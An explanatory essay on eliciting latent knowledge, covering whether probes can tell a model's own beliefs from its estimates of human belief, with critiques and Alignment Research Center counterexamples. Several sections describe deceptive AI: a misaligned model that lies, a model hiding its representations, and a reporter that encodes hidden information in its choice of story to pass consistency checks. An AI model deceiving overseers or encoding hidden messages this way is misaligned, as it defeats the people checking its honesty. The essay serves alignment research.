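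As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a truth-probe experiment of this kind on talkie or any other vintage model. Talkie may be too weak for a low score to mean much. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, it answered 35.6% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, where guessing among four options would get about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third as many parameters, got 51.6%. Talkie has written some correct Python programs after seeing examples, but all of them are one-liners or small edits to those examples.

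Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model might still not outperform the scientists of 1930. Its best chance may be in narrow tasks that use evidence already in print at the time, such as checking published calculations or combining findings from books that no one had read together.

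## Can the model's own belief be told apart from its estimate of human belief?

Suppose a future language model stores one feature for what it takes to be true and another for what people would say. A probe fitted to ordinary facts could find either feature or a mixture of the two. In 2022 Burns sketched a way to pick out the model's own belief without labels. He thought almost all of the difficulty might lie in narrowing the candidates to a short list.

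### Four hypotheses and a few bits

Burns's plan rests on four hypotheses about such a model:

1. It consistently represents only a few truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find all of them.
3. One of them is the model's own belief.
4. Researchers can make the remaining choice without labels.

He based the first hypothesis on what is useful to a model. For a random question, it may help the model to work out whether an answer is true and whether people would think it is true. It would rarely help to work out whether Bill Gates would think so, unless the prompt is about his views. Researchers could find all the features by running contrast-consistent search once, then repeatedly searching for another direction that also has a low loss but gives answers uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

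Each yes-or-no fact about the right candidate can halve the list, so choosing among *n* candidates takes log₂ *n* bits, which is 1 bit for two candidates and 10 bits for 1,024. Burns expected to need between 1 and 3 bits, and he thought even 10 probably wouldn't be very different.

Even if the list had a separate feature for each of the world's 8 billion people, picking out the model's own belief would take only about 33 bits. With the right labels, 33 well-chosen questions could be enough. The main obstacle is that nobody has labels for the questions that would separate the model's own belief from its estimates of what people believe, so each bit has to come from some other property of the model's own belief.

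### Questions that only the model can answer

One way to tell the two apart is to use questions that only the model can answer. On these questions, the human-belief feature should give a probability near 0.5, while the model's own belief should be close to 0 or 1. Researchers can use this test without knowing the answers, as long as they choose questions on which people have no opinion.

Here is an example with invented probabilities, in which researchers have found two probes and don't know which is which.

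| Question | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Does this new compound melt at a higher temperature than that one? | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Is this star older than that one? | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Is this 300-page proof, which nobody has read, correct? | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Probe A's scores differ from 0.5 by an average of 0.45, while probe B's scores are all exactly 0.5. Probe A must therefore be the one that reads the model's belief, which supplies the one missing bit of information.

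The questions need some care, because people who know nothing about a case may still lean toward one answer. If you ask whether a random chemical cures malaria, most people will say no. Questions that compare two similar things avoid this bias.

The test also needs probes that give meaningful confidence scores, and current probes do this poorly. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) found that contrast-consistent probes sometimes had a loss above 0.20 on new questions. A probe that scored every text 0.4 would have a loss of 0.20, since (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² + 0.4² = 0.20. The contrast-consistent probes were often confident that "yes" and "no" were both right, or both wrong. The methods that Canavan and colleagues tested were also far too confident about political claims that have no objective answer.

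### When people are confidently wrong

One objection to the test is that people are often sure of false claims, and a feature that tracks their beliefs will assign those claims a high probability. Suppose two referees read the 300-page proof, miss an error and declare the proof correct. The human-belief feature rises from 0.50 to 0.99 while the model's own belief stays at 0.05, so on this question alone the test would favour the wrong probe.

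Burns replied that researchers can choose the test questions, so they can leave out any on which people have an opinion. The questions about the compound and the star are enough to identify probe A. Researchers can then apply probe A to the proof and learn that the model believes the proof is flawed. If they mistakenly leave the proof in the test, probe B's average distance from 0.5 rises only to 0.16, which is still smaller than probe A's.

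This reply works if the probe must track either only the model's belief or only human belief. Here are the same questions after the referees' verdict, with two more candidates.

| Question | Model's belief | Human belief | Mixture of the two | Fictional oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Star | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Proof | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

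The mixture adds the two features before converting the total into a probability. The model's belief contributes +3 or −3. Human belief contributes nothing where people have no opinion, so on the compound and the star the mixture matches the model's belief and passes the test. On the proof, human belief contributes +4.5, so the total is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 and the probe gives the referees' wrong answer. Such a mixture tracks the model's belief where people are unsure and human belief where people are confidently wrong.

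The model can simulate an oracle, a character who is certain of everything. A probe that tracks the oracle's beliefs also passes the test, and researchers who kept the most confident probe would end up with that one.

Another candidate is a prediction of what people would conclude after further study. The model could make such a prediction confidently about the compound and the star even though nobody has an opinion on them yet. The Alignment Research Center describes a similar problem with proposals to train a reporter on a series of increasingly careful human evaluators. The reporter is meant to extend the series all the way to the truth, but it could instead learn to imitate an evaluator who is more careful than any in the training data and still misses some kinds of tampering.

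### A liar that knows it is lying

Burns proposed another test for a harder case, in which the model also represents what a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with ours, would say. Such an AI could know as much as the model does, so confidence would not distinguish what it would say from what the model believes.

Suppose researchers have found both the model's own belief and its estimate of human belief, but don't know which is which. A misaligned AI that tells people what they already believe is lying wherever the two disagree. Burns suggested that a deliberate liar has to keep track of when it is lying. If so, the activations behind the liar's answers should predict where the two disagree better than the activations behind honest answers do.

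Suppose the two features disagree on 200 of 1,000 questions. Researchers train two probes to pick out those 200, each using the activations behind a different feature's answers. If one probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and the other 0.60, the first was probably trained on the liar's activations.

This assumes researchers can separate the two sets of activations. If the model computes both answers in a single pass, the same activations contain both, and the comparison is meaningless. Researchers would probably have to run the model twice, with a prompt for each speaker. The comparison also requires that the honest speaker's activations don't reveal where the other speaker would lie. They might well do so if the lies are mostly about one topic, such as the AI's own plans, because a probe could recognise that topic in either run.

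Burns supposed that researchers could force the simulated liar to be aware of its lies. He also assumed that the model doesn't try to hide its representations, and that the liar it simulates doesn't know about the test.

Even if all this holds, the test doesn't help with sincere mistakes. The referees who passed the proof believed it was correct, so simulating them doesn't require tracking a lie.

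### How many believers does a model contain?

Critics of Burns's plan have mostly disputed its first hypothesis, that truth-like features are few. In *Discussion*, a forum post about their paper on unsupervised methods, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) expect powerful models to simulate a great many other agents and to store those agents' beliefs much as they store their own. The post's examples are political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people, whose beliefs all help to predict internet text. Each set of beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge. The researchers had already proved that the loss used in contrast-consistent search can't rule out even an arbitrary yes-or-no feature.

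Huben (2022), in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, expects that a model good at role-play could have hundreds of truth-like features, including an "anarcho-syndicalist-superhuman" and a "banal-liberal-superhuman". Picking the right one from two hundred candidates takes fewer than 8 bits of information, but it is hard to see where that information would come from. These characters would be confident on hard questions, so they would pass the first test, and sincere, so they would also pass the second. A vote among them could give the wrong answer, and Canavan and colleagues solved only part of the problem by combining many probes.

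Stricter tests of logical consistency might rule out some candidate features. People tend to judge that a woman with a history of activism is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A feature that tracked human judgment would repeat this mistake, while a more capable model's own beliefs should contain fewer such contradictions. But the beliefs of a simulated superhuman could be just as coherent as the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that a very capable AI would have mostly coherent beliefs, because keeping probabilities consistent takes an enormous amount of computation.

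In a poll of five of the paper's six authors, respondents were more than 95% confident that contrast-consistent search is unlikely to be directly helpful for putting alignment strategies into practice. They were 70% confident that the same is true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. These estimates concern practical usefulness, not whether a model's belief can in principle be identified.

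Their direct evidence that the model represents many entities' beliefs is weaker than these figures might suggest. They tried to show the method finding the beliefs of other entities, using statements where a political stance is associated with mistaken beliefs, but mostly got inconsistent and inaccurate probes. Most of the researchers still gave their original hypothesis a probability of about 90–95%, and one gave it 75%.

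Roger tested how many directions can appear to represent truth by running contrast-consistent search 20 times, each time requiring the new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 runs. With UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, it went from 92% to 91% after the first direction was excluded. Sums of these probes often worked well too. Each of the 20 probes can be included in a sum or left out, which gives 2^20 combinations, so Roger concluded that choosing among them takes at least 20 bits of information.

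Burns replied that the 20 directions might give nearly the same answers, in which case they amount to one feature. For example, if 20 activations each contain the same truth value plus a little independent noise, there are 20 perpendicular directions that all read it well. Roger also found that removing the single direction between the average true and average false activations reduced every probe to chance, which fits this explanation. For eliciting latent knowledge, it matters most whether the 20 probes disagree on questions that people get wrong, and Roger's standard benchmarks were not designed to test that.

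### Does a model file its own beliefs separately?

Farquhar and colleagues find it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the beliefs of the agents it simulates. If so, researchers could try to tell the two apart by looking for that difference instead of for consistency. The team tried to think of ways to do this but could not.

Experiments with stories show that models can at least distinguish a character's belief from the facts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one with stories in which somebody moves an object while the main character is away. Linear probes on two 7-billion-parameter models could read both where the character thinks the object is and where it really is.

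Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where a model separates a character's belief from reality. A model that has read "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red" can answer "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup. The researchers copied small parts of the model's activations from one prompt into another and watched how the answer changed. One part, which they call a slot, holds a colour without marking it as belief or fact. Changing it moved answers about reality 89–95% as strongly as answers about belief. A different part, at the position where the model is about to answer, determines whether the model reports Anna's belief or reality.

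If models store what they learned in training the same way, a probe on the slot could detect a belief without revealing whose it is, and researchers would do better to study the part that does the selecting. But "reality" in these prompts is whatever the text states. The model has no view of its own about Anna's cup, so the experiment doesn't show how it stores a fact it knows but most people get wrong.

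### A reporter that picks a story

A linear probe can only read features that the model already has, but a more powerful reporter can pass checks for confidence and consistency without reporting what the model believes.

One example is the modified human simulator in the Alignment Research Center's review of prize entries. This simulator uses the predictor's internal state to choose at random among stories that fit the footage.

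Suppose a person who saw the footage would think the diamond is 90% likely to be safe and 10% likely to have been taken by a thief who faked the picture. The reporter takes two digits from the predictor's activations. If they are between 00 and 89, it answers every question as if the diamond were safe, and otherwise as if the thief had taken it.

| What really happened | Direct reporter says "stolen" | Human simulator says "stolen" | Story-picking reporter says "stolen" |
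|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe (100 runs) | 0 | 0 | about 10 |
| Diamond stolen, picture faked (100 runs) | 100 | 0 | about 10 |

The story-picking reporter's answers depend on the predictor's state and fit the footage, and they never contradict one another because they all come from one story. The reporter also gives a definite answer where a person would say "50/50", so it would pass Burns's first test without using any knowledge that people lack. Repeating the question wouldn't expose it either, since the same state always produces the same digits, and so the same story.

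Some entrants tried to defeat this reporter by passing its answers to another AI, which has to use them for a task such as guessing the predictor's activations. Answers that depend on arbitrary digits should be hard to use. But a reporter could encode useful information in answers that nobody can check, such as claims about the dark side of the moon. Even if researchers stopped asking about the moon, they would still need to ask whether someone tampered with the camera. If the footage leaves that open, the reporter can use its answer to that question as a code too.

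The Center gave prizes to the better proposals of this kind because the counterexample needs the extra assumption that a reporter can encode information efficiently in its choice of story. A linear probe can't choose a story unless the model has already chosen one and stored the result.

### True under the wrong dictionary

Even if researchers could guarantee that a reporter never misstates what it finds in the predictor, the reporter would still need a mapping from human words to the predictor's features. Training would select the mapping that best fits the teacher's answers.

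In logic, a sentence is true or false under an interpretation, which is a choice of what its words refer to. Kurt Gödel proved that any set of sentences in standard formal logic that doesn't contradict itself is true under some interpretation. A large network contains many things that words could refer to, so a reporter may be able to find an interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true, including the mistaken ones.

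| What happens | Feature 1: diamond in the vault | Feature 2: diamond on the screen | Teacher's answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | 0 | 0 | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | 0 | 1 | Yes |

If the dictionary links "the diamond is in the vault" to feature 2, all three of the teacher's answers are true. The reporter is then honest according to the dictionary but wrong about whether the diamond is there.

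More data would remove dictionaries that fit by accident. An unrelated yes-or-no feature has a 1 in 2^n chance of matching *n* answers. Among 4,096 such features, the expected number that match by luck is about one for 12 answers and about 0.001 for 22. But feature 2 doesn't match the teacher by accident, so it would keep matching however many answers we collected from a teacher who trusts the screen. A dictionary that can use any function of the activations could fit the answers even more generally, by working out what the teacher would say and then constructing an entry that makes it true.

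*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about a standard interpretability method. Under this method, a network counts as carrying out an algorithm if their parts can be mapped to each other so that changing a part of one has the same effect as changing the matching part of the other. The paper shows that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. It also reports perfect matches for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

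The problem doesn't arise if the map has to be linear, which is a good reason to prefer linear probes. But a linear probe can miss knowledge that a model stores in a more complicated form, and it can still read feature 2 as easily as feature 1.

To choose between those two features, researchers need evidence other than the teacher's answers about the vault to show what each one represents. One proposal is to train the reporter on the judgments of interpretability experts, who examine parts of the network and say what each part represents. The experts could also follow a feature from its first appearance in training and see which data produced it. The reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the experts make, but its training would at least depend on how the predictor works.
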